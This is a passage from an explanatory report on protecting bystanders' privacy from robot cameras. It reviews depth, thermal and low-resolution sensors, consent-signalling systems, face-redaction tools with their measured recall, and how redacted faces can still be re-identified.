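The privacy test was also fairly easy to pass. The researchers gave an AI model 130 pictures of faces, cards, passports and chats and asked whether each contained readable private information. The model found none in the 16 by 16 pictures, but it also found none in 27% of the sharp ones. When the question didn't mention readability, the model flagged about half of the 16 by 16 pictures, sometimes because of the outline of a bank card.

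### Measuring distance instead

A depth camera records the distance to each point but not its colour, so a passport appears as a flat rectangle and a phone screen appears blank. This suits obstacle avoidance, because the robot needs to know distances. Recognising objects is harder, since a door and a wall panel can have the same shape.

Huang, Pan and Bennewitz (2026), in *Depth-Only Open-Vocabulary 3D Semantic Segmentation For Privacy-Preserving Robotic Applications*, measured how much harder it is to label objects without colour. They used no colour at any stage, not even to build the map. Without it, one program's overlap score fell from 51.5 to 31.6 out of 100 with 20 kinds of object, and from 14.3 to 4.5 with 200 kinds. A program built for shapes alone scored 58.9 on the 20 kinds, better than the first program did with colour, but it also did poorly on the finer distinctions. They then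 added a correction step, which keeps labels that stay the same when the software rotates or rescales the scene and revises the others. In a real room, a robot using the correction to look for a chair, a sofa, a desk and a door proposed eight places to stop, six of them valid. Without the correction, only five of 11 were valid.

Adding very coarse colour to a depth image helps somewhat. In *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB*, Huang, Daniel and colleagues (2026) combined a sharp depth image with a colour image of 16 by 12 pixels. On scenes like those it had trained on, the system scored 72.2, against 68.4 for depth alone, 40.6 for the coarse colour alone, and 71.2 for a strong program using sharp colour and depth. On an unfamiliar set of photographs, the sharp-colour program scored 50.6 and the coarse system 41.2, so the coarse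 system is less reliable in a new place. In a real room, it led a robot to five of six objects, missing one of two chairs, and also detected two tables that weren't there. The software took 0.37 seconds per picture, during which the example robot would roll half a metre. That is fast enough for finding a door, but braking would need a simpler and quicker system.

Both studies tested what an attacker could recover. Text-reading software correctly read 331 of 384 pieces of text in sharp photographs of cards, passports and chats, and none in the depth images or the tiny colour images. An AI model identified hair colour, eye colour and glasses 95% of the time in sharp photographs and never in the other two kinds of image. The researchers also used software to generate a colour picture from each depth image. These pictures showed the right hair colour, eye colour and glasses 22.5% of the time,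 hardly better than the 21.7% for pictures generated from someone else's depth image.

Those tests covered text and appearance, but not identity. Huang and colleagues explicitly excluded recognising people from their gait or body in depth data. A precise depth image taken at 0.4 metres also shows the shape of the nose and brow, which is much the same information some phones use to unlock.

Buyers should also check how a depth camera measures distance. Some models compare two ordinary or infrared pictures, in which faces may be clear. Others send out light and time its return, but can also produce a greyscale image. An operator that chooses a depth camera for privacy has to make sure these pictures never leave the sensor.

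Outdoors, measuring distance isn't always enough. The example robot has to cross roads, and a depth camera can't tell a red signal from a green one. The 32-pixel picture is also too coarse, because a 20-centimetre light ten metres away covers 0.6 pixels, compared with 12 in the full picture. The operator could fit a second, sharp camera and turn it on only at crossings, ideally aimed above head height. The 2016 paper *Privacy-Preserving Human Activity Recognition from Extreme Low Resolution* suggests a similar approach, in which a camera records coarse video and uses high resolution only when that video points to something like an emergency. Recording sharp video only when needed exposes far fewer people than recording it constantly, although a sharp camera on a robot can always be misused.

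### Blur, heat and changes in brightness

A lens focused at infinity can also hide faces. It blurs each point of a nearby object into a disc that, measured at the object, is as wide as the lens opening. With a two-centimetre opening, a 16-centimetre face is therefore only about eight discs wide, whether the person is three metres away or 0.4. Coarse pixels, by contrast, show more detail as a face gets closer. Obstacles also blur by two centimetres, but that hardly matters to a robot steering around them. An ordinary robot camera has an opening of perhaps two millimetres, so it barely blurs a face.

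Software that knows the pattern of a blur can partly reverse it, and Wei and colleagues report that simple defocus is vulnerable to this. Researchers responded by adding a phase mask, a thin transparent plate that scatters light in a more complicated way. They design the plate by computer, together with the software that will use the pictures. Some of these systems reduce face recognition to almost random guessing but still let the software recognise actions. An attacker who works out the pattern of a fixed plate may still be able to reconstruct the faces, so the newest designs change the pattern with every picture. That requires extra hardware, calibration and power, which are hard to provide on a small robot.

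Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off. They work in the dark and clearly show a warm body's outline and posture, but not print or the colour of someone's clothes. *Privacy-Preserving Person Detection Using Low-Resolution Infrared Cameras* (2022) covers software that finds people in coarse thermal images and can run on small devices. A sharp thermal camera could still reveal who someone is, since software can compare the heat patterns of faces. Thermal cameras miss things at the temperature of their surroundings, such as a parked bicycle. A coarse one would therefore work best with a distance sensor, which finds the obstacles while the thermal camera indicates which of them are people.

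Each pixel in an event camera sends a signal only when its brightness changes, with the time and whether it became lighter or darker, so the camera records no complete pictures. A fixed event camera in an empty room produces almost no data. On a moving robot, every edge in the scene shifts, including the edges of eyes and mouths, and software can rebuild a greyscale video from the signals. Event cameras react very quickly, which is a good reason to put one on a robot, but a high-resolution one does not hide who someone is.

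### Combining frames, and people who know each other

A robot usually takes more than one picture of someone. As it moves, each pixel averages a slightly different patch of the person's face from one frame to the next. Software can line up the frames and work out detail that no single frame contains. Ustinova and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep multi-frame face super-resolution*, used these small differences to identify people in online videos notably better than they could from single enlarged frames. Hwang, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Collaborative Feature Aggregation for Face Super-Resolution and Robust Re-Identification*, rebuilt faces from images of 32 by 32 pixels. Using two images instead of one raised the similarity between the rebuilt face and the real one from 0.674 to 0.792, on a scale where 1 means identical facial measurements.

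At three metres, a face is 32 pixels wide in the example robot's full picture, so these results are mainly a warning about ordinary cameras. Reconstructing a face from the coarse picture, which is only 32 pixels wide in total, is much harder because the same face is 1.6 pixels wide. To put ten pixels between the pupils, the software needs a face about 25 pixels wide. It would have to make the grid about 16 times finer in each direction, which takes at least 16 × 16, or roughly 250, well-aligned frames. Capturing them takes about eight seconds at 30 frames a second. Few pedestrians hold still that long, and noise would spoil much of the result. At 0.4 metres, the face is 12 pixels wide in the coarse picture, and four or five frames could be enough in principle.

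Real footage helps an attacker less than laboratory images do. *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018) reports that sharpening software improved the recognition of coarse faces very little, and did worse on real surveillance images than on shrunken photographs. Sharpening software has improved since then, but shrunken photographs are still cleaner than real surveillance images. Tests that use them probably overstate the performance of attackers' software as much as that of navigation systems. Until someone repeats the recognition and navigation tests with real coarse sensors, an operator should delete coarse frames as promptly as sharp ones, and record no more of them per second than the robot needs.

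Merino and colleagues tested strangers, but friends and relatives are much better at recognising someone. *The Role of Familiarity for Representations in Norm-Based Face Space* summarises earlier research that found people recognise familiar faces well even in low-quality images but are rather poor at matching unfamiliar ones. *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments* describes a 2011 experiment in which British participants sorted photographs of Dutch celebrities into too many different people, while Dutch participants who knew the celebrities sorted them perfectly. That experiment used ordinary photographs, so it doesn't show how few pixels an acquaintance needs to recognise someone.

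The protection therefore depends on who gets the footage. A labeller in another country would probably learn nothing about the woman and her son from a 32-pixel video, but their neighbours might recognise them immediately.

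## How does a robot tell bystanders from the people it serves?

A camera with resolution too low to show faces protects customers and passers-by equally. An operator that needs a sharper camera, for instance to read traffic lights, has to hide people with software instead, and can choose whom to hide. Hiding everyone is simplest, but some robots have to treat certain people differently. For example, a home robot may have to bring pills to the right grandparent while a plumber, a babysitter and a child's friends walk through the kitchen.

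A robot doesn't always need to see people's faces to serve them, though. The example delivery robot can unlock its lid when the customer types an order code or presses a button in an app. Whoever has the code gets the food, and the operator can hide that person in its recordings along with everyone else.

Home robots have better reasons to record some people and not others, since owners may want to make video calls or keep clips of their children. The families who worked with Li and colleagues wanted each person to see only the stored data that concerned them, such as video they appeared in. To do this, software would have to identify who appears in every clip.

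An operator can pick from four rules, or combine them.

| Rule | What the software has to work out | Who is likely to suffer from mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide everyone | Where the people are | Users who wanted to be visible |
| Show only people who have enrolled | Whether a face or voice matches a stored sample | A guest who looks like a resident |
| Show whoever is engaged with the robot | Who is looking at it, talking to it or standing close | Passers-by who stop to look |
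| Hide whoever signals a refusal | Which person sent the signal | People who never noticed the robot |

Enrolment suits a household. The robot stores face samples from residents who agreed, compares every face it meets with them, and hides any that don't match. It still measures a visiting plumber's face, which raises the same legal difficulty as the hotel's VIP cameras, but it can discard that measurement at once and keep only the residents' samples.

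### Guessing from attention

*BystandAR* (Corbett, David-John and colleagues, 2023) tries to infer who is involved in a conversation. The system runs on an augmented-reality headset, which overlays computer graphics on the wearer's view, tracks their eyes and picks up their voice. The design relies on psychology findings that people look at a conversation partner more than 60% of the time, while a stranger starts to find eye contact unwelcome after about three seconds.

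The software labels every face a bystander at first. It then measures how long the wearer has looked at each face, as a share of the time since that face appeared. Once the share passes 25%, or 15% if the wearer is also speaking, the face becomes a "subject". The software shows a subject only while the wearer is looking at them. It covers everyone else's face with a solid mask, because blur can sometimes be reversed, and flattens their features in the depth image.

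Finding faces is the slow part, so the software does it only in every eighth frame. In between, it uses the headset's map of the room to keep each mask in place when the wearer's head turns. The software ran at 52.6 frames a second, or 33.6 when it also passed masked pictures to another app. Looking for faces in every frame cut those rates to 15.2 and 11.5.

In the main test, sixteen people held three-minute conversations about two metres apart, with up to three bystanders present. The system hid 98.14% of bystander faces, counted frame by frame, and left the subject visible in 96.27% of frames. With stricter thresholds, it hid 99.32% of bystander faces but left the subject visible in only 93.63% of frames. In a separate trial with a moving bystander, it hid 88.3% of bystander faces.

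Much of this doesn't transfer to a robot, because a robot has no wearer. Its cameras point at anyone it might hit, so their direction doesn't indicate whom it is serving. The operator could use the gaze of the people around the robot instead, but bystanders stare at robots too. Corbett and colleagues also tested an older program that classified people partly by head position, gaze and distance from the camera. When the only person in view wasn't interacting with the wearer, the program labelled that person a subject in every frame. A sidewalk robot would be in that situation for most of the day.

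Distance is no better as a clue on a sidewalk, where everyone passes close by. Speed is a problem too. Corbett and colleagues calculated that a face moving sideways at 0.97 metres a second, slower than the typical walking speed of about 1.4, could move out from behind its mask before the software next searched for faces. At the lower frame rate that applies when pictures leave the software, the threshold drops to 0.63 metres a second. A faster processor would fix this.

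The social pressure on the wearer would be harder to replace. A wearer who wants to expose a stranger's face has to stare at the stranger, who will probably notice, but a remote operator can stare at anyone unseen.

Attention also doesn't imply consent. *BLINDSPOT* (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025) gives the example of a headset wearer who asks a stranger for directions. Because the wearer looks at the stranger and talks to them, the system would uncover the stranger's face, although the stranger has agreed to nothing. Someone who helps a delivery robot off a kerb would be in the same position. The part of BystandAR most worth copying is its default of treating every face as a bystander's until there is evidence to the contrary.

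### Letting people signal

Al Aaraj and Markopoulou's system, which runs on an ordinary phone, lets bystanders decide for themselves whether to have their faces blurred. A person can ask the camera to blur their face by swiping a hand across it, wearing a small light that blinks a code, or pressing a button on a radio tag. The tag uses ultra-wideband, a kind of radio that measures distance and direction precisely.

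| Signal | Range | Success with one person walking | Success with six people moving | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand swipe | 3 m | 90% | 82.5% | 0.2 s |
| Blinking light | 10 m | 80–90% | 82% | 0.7 s |
| Radio tag | 10 m | 95–100% | 90% | 2 s |

Each figure for one person comes from only 20 attempts per distance, so a single failure separates 95% from 100%. Bright light (1,000 lux in the test) reduced the blinking light's success at ten metres to 65%. Full daylight is usually at least ten times brighter, so the blinking light would probably do worse on a summer sidewalk.

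The delays matter more for a robot than for a phone. If the example robot and a woman approach each other at 1.4 metres a second each, the gap between them shrinks by 5.6 metres while the radio tag completes its request. She would have to press the button about ten metres away for the blur to start at four metres. The hand swipe is much quicker, but it works only in roughly the last second before they pass, and only if she has noticed the robot. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on camera glasses, points out that recording lights fail when people are distracted, facing away or have a sensory impairment. Those people can't signal a refusal in time either.

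With six people moving about, the phone also wrongly registered a hand swipe in about 9% of trials. A swipe in the opposite direction removes the blur, so a false detection could expose someone. A robot could avoid exposing people this way by accepting gestures only as requests to hide someone.

*Cardea* (Shu, Zheng and Hui, 2016) lets people use gestures as well, with an open palm for "no" and a victory sign for "yes". Its software recognised 97.9% of the "yes" signs but only 77.3% of the "no" signs, and missing a "no" is worse for privacy than missing a "yes". If the camera hid everyone by default, it would need to recognise only the "yes" sign.

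### The recognition problem

Cardea relied mainly on a register and used gestures as a supplement. People uploaded about 20 samples of their face to a server, with a list of the places and situations in which they wanted to be hidden. Whenever someone took a picture, the software measured every face in it and the server checked for registered users. The system hid 80.4% of the faces it should have hidden, in a test that excluded pictures where it had failed to find the faces.

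To honour refusals through face recognition, a robot has to recognise the people who refused. People who dislike face recognition would therefore have to join a face database, and the robot would have to measure everyone else's face to find theirs. A delivery company with a "do not record" list, for example, would have to store the face data of people who asked not to be recorded.

A register of fixed preferences would also be a poor guide to what people want. For *I-Pic*, Aditya, Sen and colleagues (2016) surveyed 227 people about being photographed in places from beaches to hospitals, and only about 13% gave the same answer for every place. The researchers therefore had each person's phone broadcast the preference that applied at that moment.

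If a phone only broadcasts "blur me", the camera can't determine which face is its owner's, so it would have to blur everyone in the picture. Broadcasting a description of the face would solve that, but Bluetooth passes through walls, and neighbours could then identify people they had never seen. I-Pic avoids this by having the phone broadcast an encrypted preference, while a server chosen by its owner holds a model of the owner's face. The camera reduces each face in the picture to 128 numbers and encrypts them. The camera and server then calculate how well the numbers fit the model without revealing their data to each other. The camera receives a key to read the preference only if the fit is good enough. The keys change every 15 minutes, and the camera blurs any face that has no match.

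This addresses the database problem well, since the camera's owner never gets a list of faces. However, the camera still measures every face it sees, so the design may not satisfy a law that requires consent for the measurement itself. Moving the matching onto the robot doesn't change this. The design also assumes a cooperative photographer and a device that works as claimed, and a bystander can't tell whether a passing robot meets those conditions.

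BLINDSPOT uses a radio tag instead of recognising faces. The phone works out the tag's direction and distance, finds the face at that spot in the picture and blurs it. The software loses track of a face after about a second out of sight, which ends its link to the tag. A woman who walks behind a parked van therefore has to signal again, because the software would have to recognise her to keep the link for longer.

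Tags can also create a new way to track people. If a tag always broadcast the same address, a fleet of robots could follow its owner across a city, so the address has to change often. Reinhardt and Misra (2025), in *Towards Privacy-respecting Service Robots*, propose that phones send their owners' preferences to nearby robots. They list deleting those preferences after the encounter as a research goal. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou note that no standard yet lets one tag work with every camera. Young children and people without phones would gain nothing from a tag.

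If a robot hides everyone by default, it doesn't need to recognise people who refuse to be recorded, but those who want to be visible still have to be identified. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (2026) describes SITARA, a prototype for smart glasses that blurs every face as the camera records it and stores an encrypted copy of the original. If the person in the video later consents, a trusted third party releases the key. According to the research group's code repository, SYSNET-LUMS's *Consent-Driven Privacy for Smart Glasses*, the third party has to decrypt measurements of the faces and compare them with a database to find out whom to ask. Another organisation therefore still performs face recognition, and the encrypted faces remain recoverable. An operator that never needs to restore a face should discard the original. Skipping encryption would also save power, as blurring and encryption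 together raised the energy used in the group's tests from 40 to 67 joules.

### Which mistake is worse?

A selective system can leave a bystander visible, or hide someone who wanted to be seen. Let *p* be the probability that a person has agreed to appear. Showing them does less expected harm than hiding them only if

*p* > (harm of exposing a bystander) ÷ (harm of exposing a bystander + harm of hiding a user)

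If exposing a bystander is ten times as bad, the software should be at least 91% sure before it shows a face.

Aditya and colleagues scored wrongly hiding a person and wrongly showing one on the same scale, from one to three points. That makes sense for holiday photographs, which a blurred friend can ruin. Wrongly hiding someone matters less in a robot's log, because hardly anyone wants to look at the faces in it. A user hidden by mistake can usually correct this with a code or a spoken command, while a bystander who remains visible will probably never find out.

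Selecting whom to show is also harder to justify on a sidewalk, because bystanders far outnumber customers there. Suppose the example robot meets 1,000 passers-by and 20 customers in a day and classifies each person with BystandAR's accuracy. It would correctly show 19 customers and wrongly show 19 bystanders, so half of the visible faces would belong to people who never agreed to be shown. In a home where 95% of the people in view are residents, the same accuracy would expose about one guest for every 980 residents shown. Real mistakes aren't spread that evenly, so a guest who resembles the owner's sister might be exposed on every visit.

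Selection therefore makes sense mainly in homes, and even there the robot should hide people it isn't sure about. In *See Me If You Can* (2026), an interview study by the SITARA group with nine wearers of camera glasses and nine bystanders, the bystanders thought it essential to hide people by default and wanted even stronger anonymisation. The wearers appreciated the protection but found it visually limiting and wanted to turn it on only where relevant. Robot owners would probably want the same, sometimes with good reason. For example, a carer checking remotely on an elderly man who has fallen needs to see his face, and he can agree to that beforehand.

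These rules should not apply to the software that prevents collisions, which has to detect everyone. The robot should instead hide faces in the data it stores or exports. Hiding works only on faces that the software detects. I-Pic blurred unmatched faces by default and still went against people's preferences for 14% of the 687 faces in its main test, mostly because the software had failed to detect them.

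## How reliably can software hide people in robot video?

An operator that hides everyone by default still relies on software to find them. In a comparison published in November 2026, the best tool covered about 98% of the faces in street pictures, but it is far too slow to run on a robot. A passer-by also appears in dozens of frames, and the software can fail on any of them. Someone whose face is blurred can still be recognised by their coat, build and walk.

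### Finding, following, enlarging and covering

Redaction usually takes four steps. A detector, a neural network trained on pictures with the faces marked, searches each frame and draws a box around anything that looks like a face. A tracker links the boxes of the same person from one frame to the next. The software then enlarges each box a little. Finally, it blurs the contents, covers them with a solid colour or replaces them with an invented face.

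Most face detectors were trained on photographs taken at eye level and do badly from other angles. For *RoboCap-10k*, Hughes, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 hours of robot training video from workers who wore a hat with six cameras. On 1,336 faces from sessions held back for testing, a standard detector called RetinaFace found 25%, while one the group had trained on about 1,000 hours of its own footage found 77%. For faces of 24 to 32 pixels, the figures were 1.4% and 51%. A face three metres from the example robot is 32 pixels wide. That robot's camera looks up at people instead of down like the hat cameras, but an operator that installs an ordinary detector without testing it from knee height could miss a similar share of faces.

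Engineers can make a detector find more faces by accepting more false alarms. Hughes and colleagues' detector found 88% of faces with one false alarm every five frames and 77% with one every 20. They chose the stricter setting because false alarms often blurred the worker's hands, which the dataset exists to show. A blurred hedge matters less to a delivery company, so it should choose the looser setting.

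Tracking recovers some of the faces that the detector misses. If the detector finds a woman's face in frames 10 and 12 but not in frame 11, the software can work out where the face was in frame 11. Hughes and colleagues track each face forward and backward in time, as does *EgoEMS* (2025), a collection of video filmed by emergency medical workers. *EgoEMS* added this second pass because its first tool, EgoBlur, could miss faces that were in profile or partly hidden.

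Tracking a face backward through the video covers the frames before the detector first found it, but this requires later frames, which a live system doesn't have yet. The robot could delay its video by half a second, which gives the tracker 15 later frames at 30 frames a second. The delay does no harm in a log, but it is a nuisance for a remote operator because the example robot rolls 70 centimetres in that time.

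Enlarging the box around a face, typically by 15 to 30%, takes in the hair and ears that a tight box leaves out and allows for movement. Covering the face is the easiest step, but larger faces need a stronger blur. A blur that hides a 32-pixel face at three metres may leave a 96-pixel face at one metre recognisable.

### What has to happen before storage

A company can call its redaction "on-device" even if its robots save sharp frames to their logs and blur only the copies they upload. To protect bystanders, the robot should hold each sharp frame only in working memory until the software has covered the people in it. It should then overwrite the original immediately and pass only the redacted picture to the log or the network. Engineers also have to block less obvious routes to storage, such as crash reports that copy memory, debugging modes that record everything, and operating systems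 that move data to disk when memory runs short. If the redaction software fails or falls behind, the robot should discard the frame.

*Method and system for modifying image data captured by mobile robots* (2022), a US patent application that covers delivery robots, describes a robot that stores the picture before finding and obscuring identifying details, then gives staff the obscured version. After accidents and system failures, the robot can also upload sharp, unaltered pictures for software development, but staff can't view them. According to the application, such cases typically make up less than 1% of the data. The application shows what the inventors wanted to protect, but doesn't prove that any company works this way.

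Avride, which has hundreds of delivery robots on city streets, blurs faces and number plates in the robots' snapshots before they leave the onboard computer. Nefedov (2026), the company's head of autonomous delivery, explains in *Context is king* that each robot sends a snapshot to the cloud every few seconds, where an AI model looks for situations such as an active crime scene. The blurring protects people in the snapshots, but Nefedov doesn't say what the robot stores or whether it also blurs the live feed that remote assistants can watch.

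### What a score of 97.8% measures

The most accurate tool in the November comparison is FM-Anonymize, which was built for video from self-driving cars. Buettner, Azer and Flohr made it by combining existing AI models instead of training a new detector (*Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data*, 2026).

The first model, SAM 3, outlines whatever a text prompt names. It searches for people, faces and vehicles in the whole picture and in two overlapping sections at full resolution. It then zooms in on each vehicle to look for number plates and for people behind the windows. A second model, SAM 3D Body, fits a three-dimensional body to each person and estimates which way the head is facing. The software blurs the head from hair to chin if the face is likely to be visible, and leaves the head unblurred if only the back of it is visible. When the fit fails, the software blurs the top quarter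 of the box around the person. It fills number plates with solid white, because an attacker might be able to undo a blur by combining several frames.

Buettner and colleagues measured *privacy recall*, the share of faces or license plates in a test set that the software protects. They count a face or plate as protected if the blur or fill covers at least 80% of the box that a person drew around it. They tested the software on PP4AV, a public set of 3,203 driving pictures, and on 300 of their own pictures, taken from a car and from a small vehicle on a bicycle lane. PP4AV is the fairer test because they had adjusted the software's settings on their own recordings.

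| Tool | Faces, own pictures | Plates, own pictures | Faces, PP4AV | Plates, PP4AV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM-Anonymize | 97.1% | 93.4% | 97.8% | 95.5% |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 93.7% | 73.0% | 82.1% | 87.9% |
| deface (faces only) | 96.6% | – | 15.9% | – |
| EgoBlur, default setting | 42.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% | 13.0% |
| EgoBlur, looser setting | 59.9% | 63.8% | 3.8% | 34.1% |

The 80% rule explains much of deface's drop from 96.6% to 15.9%. PP4AV's boxes enclose the whole head, while most detectors mark only the face. The researchers enlarged every tool's face regions by about a third to compensate, but a slightly off-centre blur still fails. A blur that covers 89% of a box's width and 89% of its height covers only 79% of its area, so it counts as a miss.

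The researchers also counted every face that a tool located, even if it covered less than 80% of the box. By that measure, deface found 84.8% of the PP4AV faces and UrbanAnonymizer found 99.1%, slightly more than FM-Anonymize. Many of the faces that deface missed under the 80% threshold were therefore mostly blurred. EgoBlur located only 20.8% of the faces at its default setting, so its low scores reflect real failures. Its makers developed it for video from camera glasses, so this is another case of a detector doing badly on unfamiliar footage.

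The rule also lowers FM-Anonymize's own scores for plates. The software follows the shape of a slanted plate, which leaves the corners of the upright box uncovered. Filling the whole box raised its recall on the researchers' own pictures from 93.4% to 97.2%.

Software with high recall can also blur many things that aren't faces. On PP4AV, UrbanAnonymizer blurred 46,097 places with no marked face, or about 14 per picture, while FM-Anonymize blurred two per picture. An engineer trying to learn why a robot swerved might find footage blurred by UrbanAnonymizer hard to use.

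The remaining misses are less alarming than they look. FM-Anonymize failed to protect 80 of the 3,597 PP4AV faces. Of these, 58 had an estimated size below 8 pixels, which the software deliberately ignores, 12 belonged to people facing away, and three were labelling errors. The software partly covered four of the other seven and missed three. The 8-pixel limit rests partly on Merino and colleagues' finding that people can't match strangers' faces at low resolution, but Buettner and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee protection against recognition by machines or acquaintances. In the example robot's camera, a face shrinks to 8 pixels at 12 metres.

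FM-Anonymize takes about three seconds per picture on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. Even at one picture a second, a day's recording from the example robot would take 42 hours to process. The tool is therefore suitable for processing selected clips on a server, which receives the original images before the tool hides anyone. The researchers plan to use it to train a faster detector.

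### Systems that run live

*PrivacyLens* (Iravantchi, Krolikowski and colleagues, 2024) showed that a small prototype camera could remove people from pictures before storing anything. The device pairs an ordinary colour camera with a thermal one of 160 by 120 pixels. One program looks for people in the colour picture while another marks everything at skin temperature, and the device erases whatever either program finds, plus a margin. It ran on a Jetson Nano, a computer board costing about $100, at eight frames a second, the limit of the thermal camera. The processing used less than five watts, or under 70 watt-hours over the example robot's 14-hour day.

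The researchers compared PrivacyLens with YOLO, a fast detector that uses colour alone, and Detectron2, a heavier one that needed 180 watts on a desktop graphics card. They tested in an office atrium, a family's living room and a public square. Annotators checked 3,261 pictures of people for any trace of a face, skin colour, hair colour, gender or body shape. When they compared each result with the original, they found a trace in 2.2% of the PrivacyLens pictures, 63.6% of the YOLO pictures and 60.9% of the Detectron2 pictures. Without the originals, they found traces in 0.9%, 45.6% and 42.4% respectively.

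This test is much stricter than privacy recall because a visible fingertip counted as a leak. The two colour-only programs often drew their boxes too tightly, and enlarging the boxes by 14% cut Detectron2's leak rate from 60.9% to 12.6% and YOLO's from 63.6% to 34.2%. Larger boxes couldn't help when a program missed someone completely, which Detectron2 did in 3.1% of pictures, YOLO in 14.6% and PrivacyLens in none.

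The thermal camera therefore helps in ways that a better colour detector might not, especially with people sitting awkwardly or facing away. But the prototype stood on a tripod, and its two cameras could be up to 17 milliseconds out of step. A robot turning at 90 degrees a second would shift the example camera's picture by 16 pixels in that time, which is half the width of a face at three metres. The margin around each person would have to be wide enough to cover this shift. Thermal detection also erases warm objects, including part of a sofa in the sun, which is another reason for a robot to steer by the original pictures.

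Robot computers have become faster since then. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) reports that a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a more recent small board, can detect and track fruit at 45 frames a second or more. Detecting faces is harder than detecting fruit on a farm, but the result suggests that a robot's own computer could detect and track people at 30 frames a second.

A few robots already blur people live. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that follows a written rule, such as never showing a face when a person is in view. A model that links pictures and text looks for the objects named in the rule, and the software blurs them before releasing each frame. The software met its rules between 80% and 97% of the time, depending on the scenario, and the robots still worked normally in demonstrations. EarthRovers,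 small robots that people drive remotely, also blur faces in real time. According to the operator's help page, the feature works best within about two metres. At that distance a face is still 48 pixels wide in the example robot's camera, so a blur that fails at three or four metres would leave many people recognisable.

No one has published sidewalk measurements of privacy recall for either of these systems or for Avride's. An operator that claims to blur faces live should publish its recall, broken down by distance.

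The patent application proposes a cruder method that needs no detector. It blurs roughly the top third of every picture and shifts the boundary when the robot tilts on a kerb. Suppose the example robot's camera is half a metre off the ground, points straight ahead and records 480 rows of pixels. The face of an adult of average height then stays in the top third until the person is about eight metres away, where the face is only 12 pixels wide. The method fails with people whose faces are closer to the ground. A child whose face is one metre up leaves the blurred area at less than four metres, and the face of a man crouching to tie his shoe is near the middle of the picture at any distance. Blurring the top third also hides traffic lights. Still, it works on adults whom a detector would miss, so an operator could use it as a backup.

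### From one frame to a whole encounter

A score for single pictures says little about what happens to a person who walks past. At 30 frames a second, 100 frames last a little over three seconds, about the time it takes a woman and the example robot to cover the last nine metres between them. If the software protects 97.8% of faces in each frame, it misses hers in 2.2 of the 100 frames on average. If the misses are independent of each other, the probability of at least one is

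1 − 0.978¹⁰⁰ = 0.89

By this calculation, the software leaves 89% of people visible in at least one frame, and one sharp frame can be enough to identify someone. To reduce that share to 5%, the software would have to miss no more than about one frame in 2,000.

But misses aren't independent, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and whatever confuses the detector in one frame, such as a scarf or a strong shadow, is usually still there in the next. If misses came in runs of ten frames, there would be about ten separate chances of failure instead of 100, and the probability of at least one would fall to about 20%. In the extreme case, the software would miss the same 2.2% of people in every frame and never miss anyone else.

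Correlation between misses doesn't change the average number of sharp frames. If the example robot passes 1,000 people in a day and sees each for 100 frames, it records 2,200 sharp frames whether or not misses are correlated. If misses are independent, those frames are spread over 890 people, who each appear briefly. If misses are fully correlated, the frames all belong to 22 people, who are visible the whole time the robot sees them.

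If the detector misses someone in one frame, tracking can fill the gap from the frames around it, but it can't help someone the detector never finds. The PrivacyLens tests suggest that such people exist, since the colour-only programs tended to lose people who were facing away or sitting oddly. Operators should report how many people were left visible at least once, and for how long, as well as the share of frames affected. They should also check whether the people missed throughout have something in common, such as using a wheelchair or wearing a head covering.

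The 2.2% figure also includes the tiny and turned-away faces. Counting only the seven clear failures on PP4AV gives a miss rate of 0.2%, which implies an 18% chance of at least one miss in 100 independent frames. But that rate comes from the slow tool. Hughes and colleagues' detector, at the setting they used, missed 23% of faces in single frames before tracking.

Choi and colleagues build this arithmetic into their software, which converts the model's confidence in each frame into a minimum probability that the frame is safe, then multiplies these to get a minimum for the whole video. That minimum can only fall as the video gets longer. Multiplying is cautious when misses come in runs, because the true chance that the whole video is safe is then higher than the product. The weakness is in converting confidence to probability, which relies on labelled example pictures and holds only if the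 robot's surroundings resemble them. An operator can't assume they will when it moves its robots to a new city or when winter comes.

### Can software still recognise a redacted face?

Covering a face doesn't always hide the person's identity. Buettner and colleagues tested this by using the face-recognition program ArcFace to match each redacted face against a gallery of the originals. They measured the rank-1 rate, which is how often the closest match was the right one. The test used faces at least 20 pixels wide, 225 from their own recordings and 1,136 from PP4AV. Guessing would be right less than 0.5% of the time.

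| Treatment | Re-identified, own pictures | Re-identified, PP4AV | Body-keypoint score, own pictures | Body-keypoint score, PP4AV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM-Anonymize, blur | 4.0% | 3.3% | 54.1 | 39.9 |
| FM-Anonymize, synthetic heads | 6.2% | 6.4% | 79.6 | 68.3 |
| LDFA, an older generative method | 64.9% | 78.5% | 94.3 | 89.7 |

LDFA, published in 2023, finds faces and repaints them with an image generator. Buettner and colleagues, who had to reproduce the method themselves, found that its detector missed 38 of the 225 faces in their own pictures. The face-recognition model ArcFace still recognised 57.8% of the faces LDFA repainted. The researchers caution that they compared two whole systems, with different detectors and different painted areas. Even so, software can recognise a repainted face that looks new to a person.

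Their own generator starts from the blurred head, so it never receives the original features. It still picks up some colour and lighting from the blur, which may explain why its heads are slightly easier to match than the blur alone.

The strength of the blur matters a lot. A light blur left about half of the faces recognisable, 49.8% in one set and 57.0% in the other. FM-Anonymize scales its blur to the size of the head. On PP4AV, ArcFace still matched 37 faces after blurring, and most of them (20) were among the 23 faces that the software had failed to cover.

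These rates are for an attacker using ordinary software, as Buettner and colleagues didn't test programs trained to reverse a blur. An attacker can also blur the reference photos, so that both pictures have lost the same detail. *Low-Latency Video Anonymization for Crowd Anomaly Detection* (2024), which studied the recognition of whole people, found that this reduced the protection from blurring by about 20 to 26% for one type of blur and 10 to 17% for another. A solid fill avoids the problem because it leaves nothing of the face in the picture.

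The last two columns of the table show how blurring affects the detection of body keypoints, the positions of joints and facial features that software uses to judge posture and predict where someone will step. The researchers ran a keypoint program on the original and redacted pictures and scored the agreement out of 100. Blurring only the head cut the whole-body score to 54.1 in one set and 39.9 in the other, and the score for the head alone to 22.1 and 11.7. Synthetic heads recovered much of the loss because the generator kept each face pointing the same way.

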